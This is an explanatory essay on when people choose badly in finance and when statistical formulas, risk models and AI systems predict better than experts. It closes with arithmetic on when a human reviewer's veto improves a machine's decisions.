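An American health plan usually has a deductible, the amount a patient pays each year before the insurer starts to pay. Suppose two plans cover the same doctors and treatments, but the first has a $1,000 deductible, while the second has a $500 deductible and costs $600 more a year in premiums. The lower deductible saves at most $500, so the second plan leaves the buyer $600 worse off in a year without medical bills and $100 worse off in a year with large ones. Economists call the second plan dominated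 because it costs more however ill the person gets.

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, studied the health plans chosen by 23,894 employees of a large American company. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how the employee and the insurer split the bills. Nearly every plan with a low deductible was dominated, meaning that another plan would have left the employee better off however much care they needed. Most employees chose a dominated plan, and on average the mistake cost them about 24 per cent of their premiums. Low-paid employees made it more often, and most people did not switch the following year.

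One possible defence is that someone who could not find $1,000 in a hurry might sensibly pay extra each month to avoid a large bill. Bhargava and colleagues tested other explanations by giving people hypothetical choices from far simpler menus, and people chose in much the same way. They concluded that most people did not understand insurance well enough to compare the plans' value sensibly. They also found that most employees would have done better if the company had put everyone in the single plan with the best expected value, even though this crude form of delegation ignores what employees know about their own health.

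The company was not unusual. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor estimated that the high-deductible plan dominated the lower-deductible one at roughly half of the American firms they studied that offered both. But employees can make the mistake of picking a dominated plan only because their employers offer one.

Credit cards are an even clearer test because the best way to split a repayment doesn't depend on health or attitude to risk. Someone with debts on several cards should make the minimum payment on each and put everything else towards the card with the highest interest rate. Suppose a person owes £1,000 on a card that charges 25 per cent and £3,000 on one that charges 15 per cent, and has £400 to repay this month. If the minimum payment on the 15 per cent card is £75, the other £325 should go to the 25 per cent card.

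In *How Do Individuals Repay Their Debt?*, Gathergood, Mahoney and colleagues (2018) examined the records of 1.4 million British credit card holders for 2013 and 2014. To minimise interest, those with debts on two cards should have put 97.1 per cent of their repayments beyond the minimums towards the card with the higher interest rate. They put 51.5 per cent towards it, about what one would expect if they ignored interest rates.

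Many people instead seemed to split their repayments in proportion to what they owed, which Gathergood and colleagues call balance matching. The person in the example would pay £100 to the higher-interest card and £300 to the lower-interest one. People may use balances as a guide because card statements display them more prominently than interest rates.

The researchers calculated how much interest people would save each year if they could move their debts at once to their cheapest cards, within their credit limits. The average was £65 for people with two cards and £248 for people with five. One in ten of those with five cards could have saved more than £927. These averages leave out people who cleared their cards each month or paid only the minimum on both. Including them reduces the two-card average to about a third of £65.

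Gathergood and colleagues found that people did not make fewer such mistakes when more money was at stake, even if the interest rates on their two cards differed by more than 15 percentage points or they repaid as much as £800 a month. This counts against the common explanation that working out the best answer isn't worth the trouble for a few pounds. People also did not improve in the months after opening the card with the higher rate.

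### When an apparent mistake may be a sensible choice

In a 2000 paper, Brad Barber and Terrance Odean examined the share trading of 66,465 households at a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The households that traded most earned 11.4 per cent a year after costs, while the market returned 17.9 per cent. Over six years, $10,000 would grow to about $19,100 at the first rate and $26,900 at the second. Before costs, the heavy traders did about as well as the other households, so their extra trades cost them money and gained them nothing. Barber and Odean attributed the frequent trading to overconfidence.

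Others think that sensible people could produce the same pattern. In *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019) built a model of rational households that have to pay whenever they change their investments. In the model, households that traded more had lower returns after costs, as in Barber and Odean's data, and adding mistaken beliefs did not make the model fit better. Someone who loses a job might sell shares to pay the rent, and trading costs would lower their return without their having made a mistake.

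The model shows that low returns alone do not prove that frequent traders are irrational, but it does not show that the traders in Barber and Odean's data were rational. In an earlier study of 10,000 brokerage accounts, Odean found that over the following year the shares people bought returned about three percentage points less than the shares they sold. A need for cash does not explain those trades, because someone who needs cash sells shares without buying others. So some heavy traders probably are choosing badly, but nobody can identify them from turnover alone, and a program that stopped frequent trading would also stop people who need to sell shares to pay their rent.

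Mortgages raise the same difficulty, but researchers have been able to rule out more explanations other than poor choice. Most American mortgages have a fixed interest rate for 30 years. If rates fall, the homeowner can refinance by taking out a new loan at the lower rate to pay off the old one. This costs a few thousand dollars in fees, so it is worthwhile only if rates have fallen far enough and the owner is likely to stay in the house long enough to recover the fees.

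Keys, Pope and Pope (2014), in *Failure to Refinance*, studied about a million American mortgages that were active in December 2010, when interest rates were very low. They used a formula that accounts for fees, taxes and the chance of moving. By this formula, refinancing is usually worthwhile only when rates have fallen by one to two percentage points. On that basis, 41 per cent of the households should have refinanced. Many of them probably couldn't, because the financial crisis had damaged their credit or lowered the value of their homes. Among households with good credit scores, no late payments and debts below 90 per cent of the home's value, the figure was 20 per cent.

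The median household in that 20 per cent could have saved about $160 a month. After allowing for fees, taxes, the chance of moving and the lower value of money received later, the loss was about $11,500. Two years later, rates had fallen further, and about 40 per cent of these households were still in the same home with the same mortgage.

The data do not include the households' incomes, so some of them may still have been unable to get a new loan. But Keys and colleagues also worked with a non-profit lender in Chicago that had offered 446 of its borrowers a lower rate by letter in 2011. The lender had already approved them, and they could add the fees to the loan and pay nothing up front. Even so, 84 per cent did not take up the offer. The median household among those who did not would have saved about $17,700 in interest over the life of the loan.

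After a later round of letters, the researchers reached 32 households that had not refinanced. Up to a quarter had not opened the letter. Of those who had, about a third had meant to call the lender but never got round to it, and another third thought the savings were too small to be worth the effort. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that even here some people had considered the offer and turned it down, while others would probably have been glad if somebody had refinanced for them.

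### Automatic enrolment in pensions

Pension saving is the everyday choice that people have delegated most widely, and the one with the best evidence on the results. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their monthly wages, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Employees used to have to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the payroll system signs them up and deducts a set percentage of their wages unless they opt out.

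This changes only the default. The employee has the same options as before and can leave the plan or choose a different rate at any time. A fully rational employee who could fill in the form without time or effort would therefore save the same amount either way.

In 1998 a large American company began to enrol new staff automatically in its retirement savings plan, at 3 per cent of pay. A 2001 study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86 per cent of staff who joined under the new system took part in the plan, against 49 per cent of those who had joined in the year before. Many of the new staff also kept both the 3 per cent rate and the cautious fund the company had picked for them, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. So the default probably led some people to save more than they otherwise would have, and others to save less.

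The result helped make automatic enrolment official policy. Countries including Britain, New Zealand and Italy have adopted it nationally, and a recent American law requires most new 401(k) plans to use it. But Madrian and Shea measured how many people joined the plan, not the final outcome, which is how much money people have when they retire.

Many employees who don't sign up for a retirement savings plan at once do so later, so the gap in membership between them and automatically enrolled employees shrinks with time. In a chart from the US National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 95 per cent of employees under automatic enrolment had joined after two months at the company, against about 55 per cent of those without it. By 20 months, the second group had reached about 80 per cent.

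*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked employees' savings for longer. Choi and Laibson had produced some of the early research on automatic enrolment. The study covered nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Automatic escalation raises an employee's savings rate a little each year unless the employee objects. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

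They converted each employee's record into a single number, the constant share of pay that would have built up the same savings by the time the employee left. In this calculation, they subtracted any employer contributions the employee forfeited by leaving early and an estimate of the money people withdrew when they left. They also assumed that people would move to a similar employer and behave there as they had before.

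With earlier methods, Choi and colleagues would have estimated that automatic policies at these nine firms raised saving by 2.6 per cent of income. Their fullest estimate was 0.6 per cent. For someone who earns 40,000 a year for 40 years, with investments growing at 5 per cent a year, saving an extra 2.6 per cent of income would add about 126,000 to the final balance, and an extra 0.6 per cent would add about 29,000.

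The effect shrank partly because employees without automatic enrolment raised their contributions over time and caught up. Many employees also overrode the yearly increases. In a larger set of 21 plans, only 43 per cent accepted the first increase, and 29 per cent the third. When people changed jobs, which Americans do often, they lost some of their employer's contributions and withdrew about 42 per cent of their balances in cash.

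Nine firms is a small sample, and employees at other firms may be more willing to accept increases. At plans run by Vanguard, a large American investment company, about 60 per cent of employees accept them. When Choi and colleagues assumed acceptance rates that high, the combined effect of enrolment and escalation rose from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent of income, still far below the earlier estimates. Cashing out is common elsewhere too. One pension administrator with more than two million participants reported that 40 per cent of departing workers withdrew everything.

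A 2025 post about this result on a Columbia University statistics blog is titled *The Edlin factor strikes again*. The Edlin factor is the amount by which a reader should mark down a published effect. That warning is fair for the savings estimates, but nobody has overturned Madrian and Shea's finding that far more people joined. Later researchers went too far when they used that correct result to forecast wealth decades later. Choi still regards the effects as positive, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*.

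It is harder to say whether the withdrawals are mistakes. Choi and colleagues think the same impatience that stops people from signing up also leads them to spend the money when they can. They suggest making savings from old jobs harder to reach and automatically carrying an employee's savings rate over to the next job. But a worker who has just lost a job may need the cash for rent, and a rule that locks up the money to protect impatient people would leave that worker with more expensive ways to borrow.

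The payroll system deducts the same percentage for a pension whether or not the employee has other savings, a new baby or a large debt. An employee who owes money at 20 per cent interest and puts spare cash into a pension that earns 5 per cent loses money, unless the employer's contribution makes up the difference. Employees can opt out, but those who most need to change the default may be the least likely to look at it.

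### Does it follow that a machine should choose?

Psychologists disagree about how much to conclude from mistakes like these. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people instead rely on a few mental shortcuts that often lead to errors. That became the dominant view, and it is a large part of the case for taking everyday choices away from people.

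More recently, Tomás Lejarraga and Ralph Hertwig analysed 604 experiments and found that researchers' methods had changed along with their conclusions. Earlier researchers often let people learn about a problem through experience, for instance by drawing samples one after another. After 1974, researchers mostly gave people a written description and asked for an answer. Lejarraga and Hertwig think this change did much to create the picture of people as hopelessly prone to error. Berger and colleagues raised the same concern about experiments on people working with AI.

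Field evidence suggests that people learn to avoid some financial mistakes but not others. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied four million monthly credit card statements in the United States and found that the fees people paid for late payments, cash advances and exceeding their limits fell by 75 per cent over an account's first three years. People who had paid a fee in one month were about 40 per cent less likely to pay one in the next. Yet Gathergood and colleagues saw no improvement in how people split their repayments among their cards, probably because the next statement shows the amount of a late fee, but no statement shows the interest someone could have saved by paying off a different card.

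Feedback can be an alternative to automation. If a card company printed the avoidable interest on each monthly statement, people might learn to avoid it as they learn to avoid late fees, because they would get regular practice. Feedback is less promising for refinancing. Keys and colleagues cite evidence that people who have refinanced before make smaller mistakes, but most households refinance only a few times in their lives. When they tried a letter that spelled out the savings, they detected no difference in how many people responded, although each group was too small to rule one out.

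Even where people choose badly and don't improve, automation helps only if the machine chooses better. A machine can easily do so when splitting repayments across credit cards, since the best rule needs only the balances, interest rates and minimum payments. Investment is much less clear-cut. People often split their money equally among the funds on offer. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 methods that use past returns to calculate the best mix. Across seven sets of data, none consistently beat the equal split, because the past returns were too noisy for the extra calculation to help.

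Automated investment advice has had mixed results. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied a program that recommended portfolios to a brokerage's clients. Clients who had held fewer than five stocks ended up with more diversified, less volatile portfolios and better returns. Those who already held more than ten barely changed their diversification, but traded more and did no better on average. A program can help people who choose badly without helping those who already choose well, and an average across both groups would not show this difference.

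Delegating a task such as bill payment can fix one mistake and cause another. Many cardholders have their bank automatically pay the minimum each month so that they never miss a payment. In 2022 Hiroaki Sakaguchi, Neil Stewart and colleagues reported that people who did this stopped making the larger payments they had occasionally made by hand. The extra interest cost them considerably more than the late fees they avoided. The bank's system did what the cardholders had asked, and their mistake was to stop thinking about the bill once the minimum was taken care of.

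A card company earns interest when its customers pay only the minimum, so it has little reason to suggest a higher automatic payment. Other organisations that set defaults have similar conflicts of interest. An employer that matches retirement contributions pays more when its staff save more, so it has a reason to prefer a default of 3 per cent to one of 6. An employer could enrol everyone in the best health plan, but the employers in Liu and Sydnor's data had themselves offered dominated plans. These incentives don't prove that any particular default is bad, and many employers seem to want their staff to retire comfortably, but the people least likely to check a default are also the easiest to exploit with one.

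Lenders could offer a mortgage whose rate falls automatically whenever market rates fall, so that borrowers would not need to open a letter or fill in a form. Keys and colleagues discuss this option, which requires only a simple calculation. But lenders profit from people who keep paying the old, higher rate. Devin Pope, who co-wrote the paper, told Chicago Booth, the magazine of the business school where he teaches, that the government would have to require such loans because banks are unlikely to give up those profits.

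Not everyone would gain from such a law. Keys and colleagues point out that these mortgages would cost every borrower more at the start, because lenders would expect to lose the extra interest they now collect from homeowners who don't refinance on time. That interest helps make loans cheaper for homeowners who do. Ending this subsidy would raise costs for people who already manage their mortgages well and stop the others from overpaying.

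## When do formulas and models judge better than experts?

The best way to split a repayment between two credit cards follows from arithmetic, but many other decisions depend on a prediction. A judge who releases a defendant before trial predicts that they will return to court, and a university that admits a student predicts that they will do well. When experts and statistical formulas have made such predictions from the same information, the formulas, even very crude ones, have usually been at least as accurate.

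### Counting the studies

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, compared two ways of predicting how a patient will fare in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A clinician can judge from the patient's test scores and history, or a clerk can put the same facts into a formula fitted to the records of earlier patients. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods, and the clinicians predicted better in at most one. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts that a decade later Meehl still knew of only one study that favoured clinicians, and that another psychologist soon disputed it.

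By the 1990s there were far more studies. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 of them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. The 8 studies that favored the experts were not concentrated in any one field, and Grove and Meehl attributed those results to chance and to the extra information the experts had.

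*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of this literature by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of studies, depending on the analysis, and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. In roughly half the comparisons the two were similarly accurate, and there the case for using a formula is that it costs almost nothing to run.

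### Why crude formulas do well

The simplest kind of formula multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Normally a statistician chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, and Bernard Corrigan instead drew 10,000 sets of weights at random for each problem, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction, so that better grades always helped an applicant. Dawes also tried giving every fact the same weight.

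The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The figures for judges are averages.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
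| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon graduate students' later ratings by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The 0.19 in the last row is shaky because Dawes could use the admissions committee's ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. But even models with random weights predicted better than the average judge in every row.

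Dawes compares two applicants to graduate school. One has 750 on the entrance test and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and between 3.0 and 4.0 on grades. On a scale from 0 at the bottom of each range to 1 at the top, the first applicant gets 0.83 for the test and 0.30 for grades, a total of 1.13. The second gets 0.60 and 0.70, a total of 1.30. The second applicant stays ahead until the test counts for about 1.7 times as much as grades, so the exact weights don't matter much.

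More generally, if two facts are unrelated, a formula that gives double weight to the first and one that gives double weight to the second still produce scores with a correlation of 0.80. When the facts tend to go together, as grades and test scores do, the correlation is higher. The important step is putting the facts on a common scale, which an admissions officer can't do by eye without knowing how widely test scores and grades vary.

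Equal weights can even predict better than fitted ones, because fitted weights reflect chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes says that fitting weights requires 15 or 20 past cases for each fact in the formula. In the Illinois study, which had 90 students and 10 facts, equal weights predicted better. In the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, fitted weights predicted much better.

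Experts are still needed to choose the facts that a formula uses. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features they had recorded predicted survival.

### Noise

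The strangest result in the table is that the imitation formulas beat the judges they imitated, on average, in all four comparisons. Researchers built each formula by finding the weights that best reproduced a judge's own predictions, so it contained nothing that the judge did not know. The usual explanation is that the judge has a reasonable policy but applies it unevenly, while the formula applies it the same way every time.

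Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that name. They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters, the staff who set premiums, to price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent, as if one had quoted $9,500 and the other $16,700. The same person's judgments also vary. When software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days, their figures differed by 71 per cent on average.

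Noise reduces accuracy as much as an equal amount of bias, which is consistent error in one direction. Apart from error that nobody could predict, the average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. If a doctor's estimates of hospital stays are right on average but have a standard deviation of four days around the right answer, their average squared error is 16. A formula that always estimates two days too many is more accurate, with a squared error of 4.

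Some of the variation comes from vivid facts. Dawes describes people who reject a formula because they once knew someone who defied it, such as a person with an IQ of "only" 130 who earned an advanced degree in psychology. One memorable person can affect a judgement more than a table summarising hundreds. A veterans' hospital in Michigan stopped using a formula that had outperformed clinicians at diagnosing psychosis, on the grounds that it made obvious errors. Nobody at the hospital seems to have compared those errors with the clinicians' own.

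### The broken leg

Meehl also made the best argument for human judgment. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on nine Tuesdays out of ten. This Tuesday he has a broken leg, and his hip cast won't fit in a cinema seat. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that a person can see and the formula does not use. No statistician could have included broken legs in the formula, because too few professors in the records had broken one.

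The argument is sound, but it works only if people rarely mistake ordinary facts for broken legs. Suppose a formula answers yes or no and is right in 80 per cent of ordinary cases. An expert overrides it 13 times, three times because of a real broken leg and ten times because something in the file merely looks important. The expert gains three right answers from the real broken legs. In the other ten cases the formula would have been right about eight times, so the expert gains two more right answers and loses eight. Overall the expert gains five and loses eight, despite finding every broken leg.

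Experts can't easily learn from single cases how to do better than a formula. As Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* points out, it is hard to know whether the expert or the formula is right about the case at hand, and anyone who could predict the formula's mistakes could use that knowledge to improve it. The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts making important judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and accept the answer of a simple rule. That goes too far for cases like the broken leg, where the expert knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. But extra information did not help clinicians much in Meehl's line of research. Grove and colleagues found that formulas beat clinicians by a wider margin when the clinicians had also interviewed the person.

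### Bail in New York

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 758,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The judges released about 74 per cent of defendants, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date.

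The researchers trained a model on some of the cases and tested it on others. It predicted each defendant's risk from the current charge, criminal record and age, without using race or sex. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear in court.

To show that the model would choose better, the researchers also needed to know how the people it would release instead would have behaved, but many of them were in jail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this the selective labels problem, where the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. When a judge refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court.

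This can make a bad model look good. Suppose judges jail every young defendant who has a gang tattoo and release the other young defendants, nearly all of whom return to court. The court's records don't mention tattoos, so a model trained on those records would rate all young defendants as safe and recommend releasing the tattooed ones too. The records would contain no evidence that this was a mistake.

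*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gets around this problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court, while a strict judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The model then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. If six of those ten missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 15 of the 80 the strict judge released. The comparison uses only known outcomes, because the lenient judge really did release everyone the model would release.

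The method requires the judges being compared to have similar defendants. In New York, which judge a defendant saw depended largely on who was working that day, so the researchers compared judges who sat in the same courthouse at similar times. The extra defendants that stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk, instead of being the next riskiest people. Starting from the most lenient judges' cases, the model could match the stricter judges' reduction in missed court dates by jailing about half as many extra people.

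Contraction can show only what happens when a lenient judge becomes stricter, so it can't show what would happen if people whom even lenient judges jail were released. To estimate that, the researchers assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded history. On that assumption, using the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures to appear. These estimates are less certain than the contraction result, though that result makes them more believable.

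Judges might care about more than missed court dates, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked how the model's choices would affect crime. Those choices reduced every category of crime they measured, including violent crime. They could also set the rule to jail a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants and keep most of the gain.

The study also tested for broken legs on a large scale. Judges see the defendant in person, while the model has only the file. The researchers trained another model to predict the judges' decisions from the file alone, then ranked defendants by its predictions. This model of the judges did better than the judges themselves, as Dawes's had. So whatever the judges noticed in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner, seems to have made their decisions worse on average.

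These results come from a simulation on past cases. No court in the study let a model make its decisions, and judges who do receive risk scores often overrule them.

A good model also doesn't have to be complicated. *Psychological AI* describes a method for predicting missed court dates that selects a few facts, fits weights to them and rounds the weights to simple numbers. The article also points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that draws on more than 130 facts, was no more accurate than inexperienced people recruited online. That comparison favored the people, because they learned after each case whether they had been right. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 without this feedback, the algorithm did better than the people.

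### AI models against doctors and forecasters

Older formulas needed a person to turn each case into numbers. A language model can read the case notes directly, so it takes over part of the work in which experts had the advantage.

The largest gaps between models and experts come from written cases. In 2025 Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult diagnoses published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* into puzzles in which the solver asks questions and orders tests. Their system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, solved about 80 per cent, or 85.5 per cent when cost was no concern. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors were generalists who could not look anything up, and the journal publishes such cases because they are unusual. None of the patients was healthy, so the test did not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

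Also in 2025, a team led from Harvard and Stanford, including Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman, ran a test closer to medical practice. They gave an earlier OpenAI model, o1, and two senior doctors the same notes on randomly selected emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked for a diagnosis. At the first stage, when a nurse had only just assessed the patient, the model was right or very close in about two-thirds of cases and the doctors in about half. This is much stronger evidence than a puzzle, because the notes were real and messy. The model still worked only from text that hospital staff had written after seeing the patient, and it did not treat anyone.

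A 2026 paper by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford shows how much that text matters. Language models given a full written description of a medical problem named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. When members of the public described the same problems to the models in their own words, they identified a relevant condition less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people without the models. The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

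Forecasting allows a cleaner test, since nobody can have read the answer to a question about next month. ForecastBench, a running competition organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. In October 2025 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The organisers projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error. However, they choose questions with clear answers and fixed dates, while much of the difficulty in business or politics is working out which question to ask.

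### What a formula needs

Fitting or checking a formula requires measuring the outcome. Dawes concedes that what universities really want to predict is something like a student's fulfilment in a career, which nobody can define well and which would take 20 years to observe. In such cases he recommends choosing facts that probably matter and weighting them equally. This method is at least consistent, but no one can check whether it works.

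Equal weights can also settle a dispute about values. In 1974 Denver's police wanted a bullet that stopped people more effectively, and opponents feared worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman let policymakers decide what a bullet should achieve, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those criteria, and weighted the criteria equally. The city adopted a bullet with more stopping power than the old one and a lower risk of serious injury.

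When the true outcome is hard to measure, people often substitute one that is easier to measure, which can build past unfairness into the formula. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the program gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The program predicted costs accurately, so checking those predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

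Bail has a milder version of the same problem. Records of missed court dates are fairly objective, but arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a model that predicts arrests will rate people in heavily policed areas as riskier. Judges read the same arrest records, so giving the decision back to them does not remove the bias.

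## When does a human veto improve a machine's decisions?

A formula that is more accurate than an expert on average still makes mistakes, so organisations often keep a person who can overrule it. That person will catch some mistakes but also overturn some correct answers, and the more accurate the formula is, the more correct answers there are to overturn.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a machine answers yes or no and a reviewer may reverse any answer. Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, s the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. The reviewer corrects e × s of all cases and spoils (1 − e) × f of them. The veto improves accuracy only if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

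s / f > (1 − e) / e

A human veto makes a machine's decisions more accurate only if the ratio of the reviewer's chance of overturning a wrong answer to their chance of overturning a right one is greater than the number of correct answers the machine gives for every wrong one. The reviewer must therefore be more than 9 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one if the machine is 90 per cent accurate, and more than 99 times as likely if it is 99 per cent accurate.

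The table shows the results when a hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 cases with four different machines. The reviewer overturns 40 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones.

| Machine's accuracy | s / f needed to break even | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy with the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 120 | 70 | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 40 | 90 | 85% |
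| 99% | 99 | 4 | 99 | 89.5% |

This reviewer is four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The vetoes improve the weakest machine's results and make no difference to the second's. With the best machine, the reviewer introduces 99 errors and removes 4, which leaves the results slightly worse than those of the 90 per cent machine with no reviewer. An organisation that upgrades its software without changing its review process could therefore turn a useful veto into a harmful one. Real reviewers might overrule a better machine less often, but the reduction would have to be large to avoid making the results worse.

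Put another way, more than half of the overrides have to be right. With the 70 per cent machine, 120 of the reviewer's 190 overrides are right, but with the 90 per cent machine only 40 of 130 are. An organisation can check this from a log of its overrides, without knowing e, s or f, if it eventually learns whether each one was right. In bail decisions it often doesn't. When there are more than two possible answers, the reviewer has to do better still, because an override may replace one wrong answer with another.

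A skilled reviewer can still fail this test. Suppose a reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time alone, makes mistakes independently of the machine, and always substitutes their own answer. They overturn 80 per cent of the machine's errors and 20 per cent of its correct answers, a ratio of 4, so they improve its decisions only if it is less than 80 per cent accurate, that is, less accurate than they are.

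A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still improve its decisions by overriding it only when sure. Suppose the same reviewer feels sure in 300 of the 1,000 cases, is right in 97 per cent of those, and accepts the machine's decision in the other 700. A 90 per cent machine gets about 30 of the 300 wrong. The reviewer corrects 29 of these and spoils 8 right answers, which raises accuracy to about 92 per cent. Broken-leg cues work this way because they give the person good reason to be nearly certain. But the same vetoes make the 99 per cent machine less accurate. It gets only 3 of the 300 wrong, and the reviewer corrects those 3 but spoils about 9 right answers.

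The machine can select the cases for review instead, if it can flag the ones it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose the 90 per cent accurate machine flags 200 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these include 60 of its 100 errors. If the reviewer from the table sees only those 200 cases, they correct 24 errors and spoil 14 right answers, a net gain of 10 right answers. Reviewing the other 800 would have corrected 16 errors and spoiled 76 right answers.

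### When one mistake costs more than another

The rule above counts all errors equally, so it needs adjusting when one kind does more harm. When a machine reads a scan as clear, a reviewer who accepts a wrong reading sends a patient home with an undetected illness, while one who overturns a correct reading sends a healthy patient for more tests. The veto helps when it prevents more harm from missed illnesses than it causes through false alarms. If e is the share of "clear" readings that are wrong, the break-even ratio becomes (1 − e) / e multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a missed illness.

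Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from radiologists' recommendations that the radiologists typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. With that weighting, if 90 per cent of the machine's "clear" readings are right, the ratio needed to overturn them falls from 9 to 4.5. If 90 per cent of its "ill" readings are right, the ratio needed to overturn those rises from 9 to 18, because each mistaken override misses an illness. A reviewer with a ratio of 6 improves decisions by adding findings but worsens them by removing findings, so the sensible arrangement is to let that reviewer add findings but not remove them.

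A reviewer can be less accurate and still improve on a machine when its errors are severe, but must be more accurate when they are rare. People often defend human checks by pointing to errors that are both. Suppose a missed tumour is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a machine misses 10 tumours in 10,000 scans that it reads as clear. The reviewer from the table finds 4 of them, which prevents as much harm as 200 false alarms would cause, but raises 999 false alarms. If the reviewer found the same 4 tumours and wrongly overturned only 1 per cent of the correct readings, there would be about 100 false alarms and the veto would clearly help. The reviewer's usefulness depends mostly on how rarely they raise a false alarm, which is easy to overlook when people are focused on the tumours.

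### How people and machines do together in experiments

The same arithmetic applies to the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, since departing from a machine's advice works like an override. On average, people with a machine did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the machine (g = −0.23).

That second average combines cases with opposite results. The combination did worse than the machine alone by 0.54 when the machine was better than the person, but it beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better. This roughly fits the break-even rule, because a machine that outperforms people usually leaves them fewer errors to find and more correct answers to overturn by mistake.

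Some of the 0.54 loss is almost unavoidable, because people who picked at random between their own answer and the machine's would do worse than the better of the two. Random picking could not produce the 0.46 gain, so people in those experiments must have had some idea of when to listen to the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging which of the machine's answers to trust. That is plausible, though nobody assigned people at random to be better or worse than the machine.

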